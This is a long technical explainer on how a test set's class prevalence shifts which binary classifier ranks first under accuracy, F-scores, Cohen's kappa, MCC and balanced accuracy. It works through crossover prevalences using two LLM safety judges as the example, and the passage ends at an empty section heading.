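# How prevalence changes which binary classifier ranks best under accuracy, F-scores and chance-corrected metrics

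## What does a classifier's score depend on besides the classifier?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. Examples include spam filters, medical screening tests and card fraud detectors. To compare classifiers, people usually run them all on one test set (a collection of cases with known true classes), summarize each classifier's results with a single number, called a metric, such as accuracy or F1, and rank the classifiers by that number. The published ranking is called a leaderboard.

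The ranking of classifiers depends on the test set as well as on the classifiers, and in particular on the test set's prevalence, or class prior: the share π of cases that are truly positive. Two classifiers can keep the same error rates and still swap ranks when π changes, and the π at which they swap differs between metrics. This matters because test sets often have a different prevalence from the places where people use the classifiers. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons for the mismatch: selection bias in building the test set, the cost of collecting enough data when there is one positive to ten thousand negatives, and the lack of any single correct prevalence, since a disease classifier may face a different one in each location.

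### From error rates to the confusion matrix

The metrics are all calculated from the confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that counts cases by their true class and the class the classifier assigns. A positive case is a true positive (TP) if the classifier flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A negative case is a false positive (FP) if the classifier flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't.

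Two rates describe a classifier's behavior within each class. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall or sensitivity) is the share of positive cases that it flags as positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags as positive, and specificity is 1 − FPR. Most classifiers compute a score for each case and flag the cases above some threshold, so changing the threshold changes both rates. The pair (FPR, TPR) at a given threshold is the classifier's operating point.

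Once the operating point and the prevalence are fixed, nothing about the matrix is left open except its size. As shares of all cases:

- TP = π · TPR
- FN = π · (1 − TPR)
- FP = (1 − π) · FPR
- TN = (1 − π) · (1 − FPR)

In the tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through an example of a classifier with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1 on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. It produces 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 90 false positives and 810 true negatives.

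The number of cases cancels out of every metric below. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, shows this by rewriting the standard metrics in terms of prevalence, TPR and specificity. The size of the test set still matters because a smaller one gives noisier estimates of TPR and specificity. Brabec and colleagues point out that at an FPR of one in a thousand, 10,000 negatives produce about ten false positives, so a few more or fewer change the estimate a lot. The formulas below assume a test set large enough to make this noise negligible.

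### The metrics in three quantities

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, TP + TN. It equals the average of TPR and specificity, with TPR weighted by prevalence and specificity by 1 − prevalence, so at very low prevalence accuracy nearly equals specificity. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. The F-score (F-beta) is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 weights them equally, and a larger beta gives recall more weight. Informedness, or Youden's J, is TPR − FPR. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of TPR and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J.

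Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) need one further quantity, the share of all cases that the classifier flags:

q = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

If a classifier flagged a share q of the cases at random, its true positives would make up a share πq of the total. The real share is π · TPR, and the difference between the two simplifies to π(1 − π)J. True negatives exceed their chance level by the same amount. Kappa takes accuracy, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give, and divides by the largest value that this difference could reach, which gives the formula in the table below. MCC is the Pearson correlation between the true and predicted labels, coded as 0 and 1. Their covariance is again π(1 − π)J, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the rest. Both metrics equal 0 whenever J is 0, at every prevalence, and this is what "chance-corrected" means.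 (Li's printed formula for kappa divides the chance agreement by the number of cases. That is a slip, since the term is already a share.)

The table evaluates each formula for Baygin and colleagues' classifier, with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1, at three prevalences.

| Metric | Formula | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | π · TPR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR) | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
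| Precision | π · TPR / q | 0.889 | 0.471 | 0.008 |
| F-beta (values for F1) | (1 + β²) π · TPR / (β²π + q) | 0.842 | 0.593 | 0.016 |
| Informedness J | TPR − FPR | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Balanced accuracy | (J + 1) / 2 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Cohen's kappa | 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)q] | 0.700 | 0.534 | 0.014 |
| MCC | J · √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))] | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.074 |

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 has a precision of 0.889 when prevalence is 0.5, but only 0.008 when prevalence is 0.001. At the lower prevalence, a test set of 10,000 cases has ten positives. The classifier flags eight of them, along with 999 of the 9,990 negatives. Accuracy rises from 0.85 to about 0.90, because nearly all the cases are now negative and the classifier gets 90% of negatives right.

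*ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes an algorithm with regulatory clearance for detecting unsuspected pulmonary embolisms on scans, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show an embolism, its accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alerts are false alarms.

Prevalence can also make a useless rule rank first. In another of the tutorial's scenarios, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that labels every case negative is right 9,900 times, for an accuracy of 0.990. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of 0.949. Balanced accuracy ranks the model higher, at 0.875 to the rule's 0.500. Accuracy would give the same two scores if half the cases were positive and the error rates stayed the same.

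A score also depends on conventions. A rule that never flags anything has a precision of 0/0, and its MCC is also undefined. Baygin and colleagues found that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0 for the MCC and, depending on a setting, 0, 1 or "not a number" for the precision. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. One of their confusion matrices gives an F1 of 0.727 with the rare class as positive and 0.984 with the common one, while the MCC is 0.715 either way.

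### When the error rates survive a change in prevalence

Holding TPR and FPR fixed while π changes requires an assumption usually called prior shift or label shift. Under this assumption, the share of each class changes but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) credits the term "prior probability shift" to Storkey.

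A classifier with a fixed threshold computes its answer from the features alone. If prevalence changes but the features of positive cases keep the same distribution, the classifier flags the same share of positive cases, so TPR stays the same. FPR stays the same if the features of negative cases keep their distribution. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses dengue as its example, with features such as temperature and white blood cell count. An outbreak that is a pure label shift changes the proportions of infected and uninfected patients who arrive, but not the distribution of features within either group.

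*The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) defines a prior shift from π to π′ as multiplying TP and FN by π′/π, and FP and TN by (1 − π′)/(1 − π). *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier gets 10 of 15 cases of one class right and 15 of 25 of the other. Doubling the class of 15 gives 20 right out of 30, so recall is still two thirds, but precision rises from 10/20 to 20/30. Opitz also shows that rescaling the classes to equal size and then computing accuracy gives balanced accuracy, which is therefore the accuracy the classifier would have at a prevalence of one half.

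Whether prior shift holds depends on how the prevalence changed. Reweighting a test set by class always satisfies it, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, because the weights don't change the make-up of each class. Random up- or downsampling of one class also satisfies it, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) names such sampling as a common source of prevalence shift. So if benchmark builders discard negatives at random until half the cases are positive, the formulas still apply at the original prevalence, apart from sampling noise.

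Baygin and colleagues themselves warn that the assumption that the distributions within each class stay the same when prevalence changes rarely holds in real data. In some fields the assumption makes no sense. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* uses weather forecasting as an example. Today's atmospheric conditions produce tomorrow's rain, so a rainier season comes about through different conditions, and there is no reason for the conditions that precede rain to keep the same distribution.

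A medical test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the population tested, a well-studied problem called the spectrum effect. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated such a test and lowered the prevalence by shifting the whole population down the scale. A larger share of the remaining positives were then just above the cut-off, so the test missed a larger share of them. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by around 30% across the range of prevalences.

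The simulated test's performance also depended on how people were distributed around the cut-off. With 20% of people ill, it had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when the population was bunched around the cut-off, and 98% and 99% when the population formed two well-separated groups. A review that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, covering 23 meta-analyses of real tests, also found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence.

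A classifier's score can also change when the mix of cases within one class changes. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a negative class made up of several finer groups. If the proportions of those groups change, the distribution of the negative class changes, even though each group stays the same. Suppose a test for one lung disease wrongly flags 2% of healthy people and 30% of people with some other lung disease. The false positive rate (FPR) is 4.8% if people with the other disease make up a tenth of the negatives, and 16% if they make up half.

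In one of the tutorial's scenarios, a classifier has 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and the number of true negatives rises from 100 to 10,000. Prevalence falls from about 48% to 1%, yet F1 stays at 0.900 and MCC rises from 0.809 to 0.899. This is not a prior shift, because the classifier gets every added negative right, so the FPR falls from 9% to 0.1%. Adding easy negatives to a test set and removing positives from it both lower the prevalence, but they affect F1 differently. The formulas in the table hold in either case, but the pair of rates that goes into them may not carry over to another test set. Two classifiers may also lose different amounts of performance when the cases get harder.

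### A changing value and a changing order

Many warnings about imbalanced data run together two separate questions: whether a metric's value changes with prevalence, and whether the order in which it puts classifiers does. Baygin and colleagues sort 22 metrics by the question of value, and precision lands among the 11 that change. Its order does not change at all. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the formula for precision by π · TPR, as Brabec and colleagues do:

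precision = 1 / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] · [FPR/TPR])

Prevalence π affects precision only through (1 − π)/π, which is the same for every classifier on the same test set. Precision therefore ranks these classifiers by TPR/FPR at any prevalence. Medical statisticians call this ratio the positive likelihood ratio.

Classifier A has TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.1, as before, and a more cautious classifier B has TPR 0.6 and FPR 0.04. Their likelihood ratios are 8 and 15.

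| Metric | A at π = 0.5 | B at π = 0.5 | A at π = 0.01 | B at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

B has higher precision than A at both prevalences, though precision falls sharply for both at the lower one. Balanced accuracy is the same at both prevalences, so A stays ahead. A has the higher accuracy and F1 when half the cases are positive, but B does when one in a hundred is. Prior shift can't change the ranking under a metric whose value doesn't depend on prevalence, but it may under other metrics, and one has to check the formula to find out.

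The difference comes from the errors that each metric counts. Precision counts false positives but not false negatives, so it has no balance between the two that prevalence could change. Accuracy and F1 count both. When a prior shift makes positives rarer, false negatives become a smaller share of the test set and false positives a larger one, so a classifier that gained recall by raising more false alarms does worse relative to its competitors. Piérard and colleagues prove a general version of this for a family of scores that includes accuracy, precision and every F-score. Computing one of these scores after a prior shift is equivalent to computing another score from the family on the original test set, with different weights on the four cells of the confusion matrix.

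Precision ranks classifiers consistently only when they are tested at the same prevalence. A's precision on a balanced test set is 0.89, while B's on a set with 1% positives is 0.13. A reader who compares those two published figures will pick A, even though B has the higher precision at any shared prevalence. Under F1, the ranking can change with prevalence even when both classifiers are scored on the same test set, so whoever chooses that set's prevalence can determine which classifier ranks higher. Brabec and colleagues warn that this invites cherry-picking. For A and B, the rankings under accuracy and F1 both reverse between 1% and 50% prevalence, but at different points.

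## At what prevalence do two classifiers change places?

The two invented classifiers from the previous section have the same accuracy at a prevalence of 23.1% and the same F1 at 12.3%. These are crossover prevalences, where two classifiers tie under a metric and their ranking reverses from one side to the other. We can find a crossover by writing both classifiers' scores as functions of the prevalence π, setting them equal and solving for π. Under prior shift, TPR and FPR stay fixed, so π is the only unknown.

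*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two "LLM judges", large language models that read other models' responses and flag the ones that violate a safety policy. The test set had 1,000 responses with known labels, of which 83 were violations. From here on, A and B refer to these two judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 63 | 47 |
| False negatives | 20 | 36 |
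| False positives | 133 | 69 |
| True negatives | 784 | 848 |
| TPR | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| FPR | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| J | 0.614 | 0.491 |

Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. Collot and colleagues report that B has higher accuracy and F1 on this test set, while A has higher balanced accuracy, the metric they recommend for choosing a judge. They don't report kappa or MCC, but the counts are enough to compute both.

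### Accuracy

The judges tie on accuracy when the extra positives that A finds are as numerous as its extra false alarms. As shares of all cases:

π · (TPR_A − TPR_B) = (1 − π) · (FPR_A − FPR_B)

Dividing gives the odds of a positive case, that is, the number of positives per negative:

π / (1 − π) = (FPR_A − FPR_B) / (TPR_A − TPR_B)

For the judges this ratio is 0.0698 / 0.1928 = 0.362, so π = 26.6%. The counts confirm this. A finds 16 more true positives than B but raises 64 more false alarms, four times as many. If the positives are quadrupled to 332 and the 917 negatives are kept, A finds 252 positives and B finds 188, so A's lead of 64 equals its extra false alarms. Both judges then get 1,036 of the 1,249 cases right, and the prevalence is 332 / 1,249 = 26.6%.

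*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) plots the same calculation. A classifier's error rate is FPR when every case is negative and 1 − TPR when every case is positive, and it changes linearly with π in between. Judge A's line rises from 14.5% to 24.1% and judge B's from 7.5% to 43.4%. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the accuracy ranking of two classifiers can reverse at most once as prevalence rises.

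In one example, Drummond and Holte use data on Japanese credit applications to compare a decision tree built by the C4.5 algorithm with a one-question rule built by a simpler algorithm, 1R. The two classifiers perform equally at a prevalence of 44.5%, with the tree better below it and the rule better above. The dataset also has 44.5% positives, so testing at that prevalence would show a tie, even though the classifiers differ at every other prevalence.

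The tie can also be found in ROC space, which plots TPR against FPR and represents each judge as a single point. An isometric is a line through the points that a metric scores equally at a given prevalence. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive the slope of these lines for expected cost, the average loss per case when each kind of error has its own weight. When the weights are equal, the slope is (1 − π)/π, the number of negatives per positive. The line through the two judges has slope 2.76, so they tie when there are 2.76 negatives for each positive, which is again π = 26.6%. If a missed violation counts four times as much as a false alarm, the judges tie at 8.3%, the prevalence of the test set, where one judge misses 16 more violations and the other raises 64 more false alarms.

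### F1 and the other F-scores

The algebra for F1 is easiest with the formula upside down:

1 / F1 = ½ · [1 + 1/TPR + ((1 − π)/π) · (FPR/TPR)]

Write this for each judge, set the two equal and multiply through by TPR_A · TPR_B. The terms collect into

π / (1 − π) = D / (TPR_A − TPR_B), where D = TPR_B · FPR_A − TPR_A · FPR_B

D is positive when B has a higher TPR/FPR than A, which means B has the higher precision. Here the ratios are 7.5 for B and 5.2 for A, and D is 0.0250. The odds are 0.0250 / 0.1928 = 0.130, so the crossover is at a prevalence of 11.5%, less than half the prevalence at which the accuracy ranking reverses.

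For a general F-beta, the right-hand side becomes D / (β² · (TPR_A − TPR_B)), so the crossover falls to 3.1% for F2 and rises to 34.2% for F0.5. Changing β can therefore reverse the order on the same data. On the original 1,000 responses, B leads on F1, 0.472 to 0.452, while A leads on F2, 0.597 to 0.525. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a formula for the β at which two confusion matrices tie. For the judges, that β is 1.20.

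The same article describes the crossover geometrically. The isometrics of accuracy are parallel, but those of an F-score, when extended, all meet at one point on the horizontal axis of ROC space, at FPR = −β²π/(1 − π). This point lies to the left of the region where real classifiers can be, and it moves further left as prevalence rises. The line through the two judges meets the axis at FPR = −0.130, so they tie under F1 when the odds π/(1 − π) are 0.130.

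### Cohen's kappa and MCC

Kappa looks awkward because both its numerator and its denominator contain π. It simplifies once the error rate E = π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR comes in. As the previous section showed, true positives and true negatives each exceed their chance level by π(1 − π)J. The error rate that chance alone would give is therefore E + 2π(1 − π)J, and

κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [2π(1 − π)J + E]

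At a given prevalence, then, kappa ranks better-than-chance classifiers by J/E. Setting J_A/E_A equal to J_B/E_B and multiplying out gives

π = D / (J_A − J_B + 2D)

with the same D as before. For the judges this is 0.0250 / (0.1230 + 0.0500), or 14.5%.

The MCC formula contains a square root, which goes away on squaring. The term q(1 − q) in its denominator is the variance of the classifier's answers. Like any variance it splits into a part within the two classes and a part between them:

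q(1 − q) = (1 − π) · FPR(1 − FPR) + π · TPR(1 − TPR) + π(1 − π)J²

Dividing by π(1 − π)J² gives

1 / MCC² = 1 + u/π + v/(1 − π), where u = FPR(1 − FPR)/J² and v = TPR(1 − TPR)/J²

Both judges are better than chance, so equal squares mean equal scores, and the tie is at

π / (1 − π) = (u_A − u_B) / (v_B − v_A)

The values are u_A = 0.329, u_B = 0.289, v_A = 0.485 and v_B = 1.019. The classifiers change places at prevalence odds of 0.076, which is a prevalence of 7.0%.

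Balanced accuracy does not depend on π, so A ranks above B at every prevalence, scoring 0.807 to B's 0.746.

### All five scores at four prevalences

Each cell below gives judge A's score and then judge B's, with the higher one in bold.

| Metric | Crossover | π = 1% | π = 8.3% | π = 20% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | none | **0.807** / 0.746 | **0.807** / 0.746 | **0.807** / 0.746 | **0.807** / 0.746 |
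| MCC | 7.0% | 0.171 / **0.180** | **0.427** / 0.423 | **0.555** / 0.519 | **0.617** / 0.526 |
| F1 | 11.5% | 0.094 / **0.126** | 0.452 / **0.472** | **0.649** / 0.607 | **0.797** / 0.690 |
| Cohen's kappa | 14.5% | 0.077 / **0.110** | 0.379 / **0.416** | **0.545** / 0.517 | **0.614** / 0.491 |
| Accuracy | 26.6% | 0.854 / **0.921** | 0.847 / **0.895** | 0.836 / **0.853** | **0.807** / 0.746 |

B is ahead below each crossover and A is ahead above it. At 1% prevalence, B leads on every metric except balanced accuracy, and at 20% it leads only on accuracy. The test set's prevalence of 8.3% falls between the crossovers for MCC and F1, so those two metrics disagree. At that prevalence, B leads on three of the five metrics, and A leads on MCC by only 0.004.

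*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) examined 9,261 theoretical combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. It found that F1 rises with prevalence, that kappa and MCC are lower when prevalence is very low or very high, and that accuracy falls with prevalence whenever sensitivity is below specificity. The two judges' scores move in the same directions. Both judges have a sensitivity below their specificity, so both lose accuracy as violations become more common. A overtakes B because B's accuracy drops more, from 0.921 to 0.746, while A's drops from 0.854 to 0.807.

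The order of the crossovers (MCC first, accuracy last) can change with a different pair of judges. Collot and colleagues give a second pair, tested on 200 positives and 800 negatives. One judge finds 50 of the positives and raises 20 false alarms. The other finds 40 and raises no false alarms. The same formulas put the crossovers at 9.1% for F1, 14.3% for kappa, 33.3% for accuracy and 61.9% for MCC.

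### When no reversal is possible

If one classifier has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than the other, it ranks first under all five metrics at every prevalence. Provost and Fawcett say such a classifier lies to the "northwest" of the other in ROC space, and Drummond and Holte say it dominates the other.

If one classifier has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than another on the same test set, correcting some of the worse classifier's false negatives and false positives, one at a time, turns its confusion matrix into that of the better one. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) proves that each correction raises accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, MCC and two-class kappa, setting aside the case where the true labels or the classifier's answers all fall in one class. The better classifier therefore scores higher on that test set. A prior shift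 leaves all four rates unchanged, so the same argument applies at any other prevalence.

The formulas above give the same result directly when both classifiers are better than chance. A higher TPR and a lower FPR raise accuracy and J, and they lower every term of 1/F1 that can change. They raise kappa by raising J and lowering E. MCC² equals J times markedness, which is precision plus negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative) minus 1. Precision and negative predictive value also rise, so MCC does too.

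The two judges are in the other situation, where one classifier has the higher TPR and also the higher FPR. Here the metrics differ in whether a reversal exists at all, and a construction in Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, makes the differences easy to see. At a given prevalence, each metric in a broad family is a point (a, b) in a square with sides of length 1. The familiar metrics have these places in it:

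- Specificity sits at (0, 0), recall at (1, 1), precision at (1, 0) and negative predictive value at (0, 1).
- Accuracy is at (π, π), so it travels from the specificity corner to the recall corner as prevalence rises.
- F1 is at (1, π) and travels from precision to recall.
- Kappa is at (1 − π, π) and travels from precision to negative predictive value.
- Balanced accuracy stays at the center, (½, ½).

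The metrics in this family under which two given classifiers tie all lie on one straight line, whose position depends only on the classifiers' TPR and FPR. For the judges, the line is 0.0448a + 0.2178b = 0.0698. Substituting the three moving points gives crossover prevalences of 26.6% for accuracy, 11.5% for F1 and 14.5% for kappa, which match the values derived earlier by a different route. The center is well off the line, since the left side there is 0.131. MCC is not in the family, so its crossover relies only on the algebra above.

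A metric can reverse only if the line passes between the two ends of its path, which means that the metrics at those ends must rank the two classifiers in opposite orders. This gives a test for each one:

- Accuracy reverses at some prevalence whenever one classifier has the higher recall and the other the higher specificity. Any pair without a dominant member is like this, so accuracy always has a crossover for such a pair, although it may lie at a prevalence that never occurs in practice.
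- F1 reverses only when one classifier has the higher recall and the other the higher precision. If A has both the higher TPR and the higher TPR/FPR, then D is negative and no prevalence solves the equation. Piérard and colleagues' 2025 article shows that the order is then the same under every F-beta, since each one is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Kappa reverses only when one classifier has the higher precision and the other the higher negative predictive value. A classifier that leads on both also has the higher J, and therefore the higher MCC at every prevalence.

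Suppose judge A raised 90 false alarms instead of 133, still more than B's 69. Its TPR/FPR would be 7.7, just above B's 7.5, and its negative predictive value would also be higher, so A would rank first under F1, kappa and MCC at every prevalence. The accuracy ranking would still reverse at a prevalence of 10.6%. At the test set's 8.3%, B would have 895 correct answers to A's 890, so B would lead a leaderboard sorted by accuracy, while A would lead under any of the other four metrics.

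### How well 83 positives pin down a crossover

Each judge's TPR and FPR are estimates, although the figures so far assume they are exact. The TPRs are estimated from only 83 cases. The Wilson score interval, which Baygin and colleagues use for proportions, gives a 95% range of 66% to 84% for A's TPR and 46% to 67% for B's. The FPRs are estimated from 917 cases, so their ranges are much narrower, at 12% to 17% for A and 6% to 9% for B.

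The crossover depends on the difference between the two TPRs, so small errors in each can move it a long way. The table shows the crossover if A had found three fewer violations and B three more, and then the reverse, with false alarms unchanged. Three cases is less than one standard error for either judge.

| Violations found by A and B | MCC | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
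| 63 and 47 (observed) | 7.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| 60 and 50 | 31.6% | 21.5% | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| 66 and 44 | none | 6.0% | 7.4% | 20.8% |

The MCC crossover is the least stable. It moves from 7.0% to 31.6% in one direction and disappears in the other, leaving A ahead on MCC at every prevalence. The accuracy crossover ranges from 20.8% to 36.7%, which is wide but still supports the claim that B is more accurate when about one case in ten is a violation. A's MCC lead of 0.004 at 8.3% prevalence does not support a similar claim for A.

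Testing the difference between the two classifiers at each prevalence is the right way to put limits on the crossover prevalence. Drummond and Holte show how to do this for error rate and expected cost. They point out that comparing two separate confidence intervals is too pessimistic, because it amounts to assuming that the two classifiers' results are perfectly negatively correlated. Instead, they resample the test set many times, keeping the numbers of positives and negatives fixed and the two classifiers' predictions for each case paired. Each resample gives a line for the difference in cost against prevalence, and the spread of the lines gives a confidence band. In one of their examples, the difference is significant only above 0.7 on the horizontal axis, which is prevalence when both errors cost the same.

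The band is narrower when the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so the test requires each classifier's answer on every case. Outsiders can't run it on the two judges because Collot and colleagues' datasets are proprietary and the published counts are totals.

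## What do accuracy and the F-scores favour as positives become rare or common?

Accuracy and F1 both favour Judge B, which raises fewer false alarms, when violations are rare, and Judge A, which finds more violations, when they are common. As prevalence falls towards zero, accuracy comes to rank classifiers by specificity alone and F1 by precision alone. As prevalence rises towards 100%, both come to rank them by recall.

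*The Geometry of ROC Space* (Flach, 2003) treats prevalence as a third axis, perpendicular to FPR and TPR. Under prior shift, a classifier's error rates don't depend on prevalence, so its point in the ROC plane stays fixed and only the isometrics, the lines of equal score, move. Two classifiers swap ranks when the isometrics rotate past the line joining their points.

Flach expresses prevalence π as the class ratio c = (1 − π)/π, the number of negatives per positive. The ratio is 1 at 50% prevalence, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%.

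### Accuracy moves from specificity to recall

Accuracy's isometrics are lines of slope c, so one extra percentage point of FPR cancels c extra points of TPR. At 1% prevalence, c is 99. Two classifiers' TPRs can differ by at most 100 points, so if their FPRs differ by more than about one point, the one with the higher specificity has the higher accuracy, whatever its recall. At 99% prevalence the lines are almost flat, and if the recalls differ by more than about one point, the classifier with the higher recall has the higher accuracy, whatever its specificity. At 50% prevalence c is 1, and accuracy ranks classifiers by J.

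A rule that never flags anything has the highest possible specificity. Its point is (0, 0) and its accuracy is 1 − π. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015), reject accuracy for problems with very many negatives because it overvalues this rule. The rule is more accurate than any classifier whose TPR/FPR is below c, that is, any classifier with fewer than half of its flags correct. Judge B has a ratio of 7.5, so it needs a prevalence above 11.7% to be more accurate than the rule. Judge A needs a prevalence above 16.0%.

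The judges' test set has 1,000 responses and a prevalence of 8.3%. The empty rule, which never flags a violation, gets 917 right, compared with 895 for judge B and 847 for judge A. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put both judges below the empty rule.

The opposite rule, which flags everything, has its point at (1, 1) and an accuracy of π, so it beats judge B when prevalence is above 68.1% and judge A when it is above 78.0%. In a toy example, Piérard and colleagues compare the two constant rules with a classifier that is right on 70% of the cases in each class, so its accuracy is 0.70 at every prevalence. The rule that flags nothing scores 0.80 at a prevalence of 20%, the rule that flags everything scores 0.80 at 80%, and the classifier wins only in the balanced case.

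### F-scores move from precision to recall

The isometrics of an F-score, as the previous section mentioned, all meet at one point, (−ℓ, 0), where ℓ = β²π/(1 − π). Flach found this for F1, and Piérard and colleagues extended it to every β. Dividing the top and bottom of the F-beta formula by π shows why:

F-beta = (1 + β²) · TPR / (TPR + c · FPR + β²)

At (−ℓ, 0) the top and the bottom of the fraction are both 0, so the isometric for every score runs through that point.

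A classifier scores higher when the line from that point to its own point is steeper. So every F-score ranks classifiers by the slope

TPR / (FPR + ℓ)

When positives are rare, ℓ is close to 0 and the slope approaches TPR/FPR, which ranks classifiers in the same order as precision. When positives are common, ℓ is so large that differences in FPR hardly matter, and the F-score ranks classifiers by TPR (recall). Both limits hold for every β above zero, but with a larger β, prevalence must fall further before the ranking approaches that of precision.

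Two classifiers tie when their slopes are equal, which gives the same crossover rule for F-beta as in the previous section. The judges tie at ℓ = 0.130. Since β and prevalence affect the ranking only through ℓ, changing one can have the same effect on the ranking as changing the other. For example, F2 on a test set with one positive to sixteen negatives ranks any group of classifiers exactly as F1 would with one positive to four.

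F1 ranks classifiers much as precision does when positives are rare enough that ℓ is small next to the classifiers' false positive rates (FPRs). At a prevalence of 1%, ℓ for F1 is 0.010 and the judges' FPRs are 0.075 and 0.145, so this is already the case.

Piérard and colleagues found the opposite in a test of 57 computer vision programs that label each pixel of a video as background or foreground. On a video called "blizzard", where only about 1.2% of the pixels are foreground, F1's ranking of the programs was closer to recall's than to precision's. In the collection that includes this video, nearly all the programs have an FPR below the prevalence, so ℓ is large relative to FPR even though foreground is rare.

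Flach also proposed a skew-insensitive F1, which does not change with prevalence. It sets c to 1, giving 2 · TPR / (TPR + FPR + 1). This is the F1 the classifier would have on a balanced test set, so judge A leads judge B whatever the real mix of cases. The appendix of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders (tools for finding interpretable features inside language models), generalizes the idea by computing F1 at any prevalence the user specifies. At 5% prevalence, B would lead A by 0.378 to 0.336. This score does not depend on the mix of cases in the test set, but someone still has to choose the prevalence, and that choice can change which classifier ranks first.

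### The rule that flags everything

True negatives don't appear in an F-score, so a rule that never flags gains nothing from a flood of easy negatives. Its recall is 0 and so is its F1. The weakness of F-scores is at the other end. A rule that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, which gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Flach and Kull show that flagging everything scores at least as high on F-beta as any rule that flags at random. They also show that any classifier whose precision or recall is below the prevalence π scores lower than flagging everything.

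At a prevalence of 90%, the always-positive baseline has an F1 of 0.947, against 0.855 for judge A and 0.719 for judge B. It overtakes B at a prevalence of 53.1% and A at 71.8%. Few safety test sets contain that many violations, but judges are also used to measure task completion, for example. If "completed" is the positive class and a model completes most tasks, a judge that always answers "completed" can get the best F1.

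The table shows which of the four contestants ranks first at each prevalence.

| Metric | Flags nothing | Judge B | Judge A | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | below 11.7% | 11.7% to 26.6% | 26.6% to 78.0% | above 78.0% |
| F0.5 | never | below 34.2% | 34.2% to 91.1% | above 91.1% |
| F1 | never | below 11.5% | 11.5% to 71.8% | above 71.8% |
| F2 | never | below 3.1% | 3.1% to 38.9% | above 38.9% |

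Once 39% of the cases are positive, flagging every case scores higher on F2 than either judge does. F2 is a popular choice when missing a positive is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Swapping the positive class

Which class we call positive is a convention, but F1 depends on it, as the first section showed. In an example from Sitarz's *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022), the same predictions have an F1 of 0.947 when the common class is positive and 0.083 when the rare class is.

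The ranking can also change if the judges' positive class is "safe response" instead of "violation". F1 then leaves out the violations a judge correctly catches instead of the safe responses it correctly passes. When violations are rare, safe responses are common, so the ranking by F1 approaches the ranking by recall for safe responses, which is specificity. When violations are common, it approaches the ranking by precision for safe responses, which is negative predictive value.

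The two judges swap ranks when violations make up 11.5% of responses under the F1 for violations, and 32.0% under the F1 for safe responses. Between those rates, the two F1s rank the judges differently. With the same answers scored both ways at 20%, judge A leads on the F1 for violations, 0.649 to 0.607, and judge B leads on the F1 for safe responses, 0.910 to 0.893.

### Choosing β by its effect on the ranking

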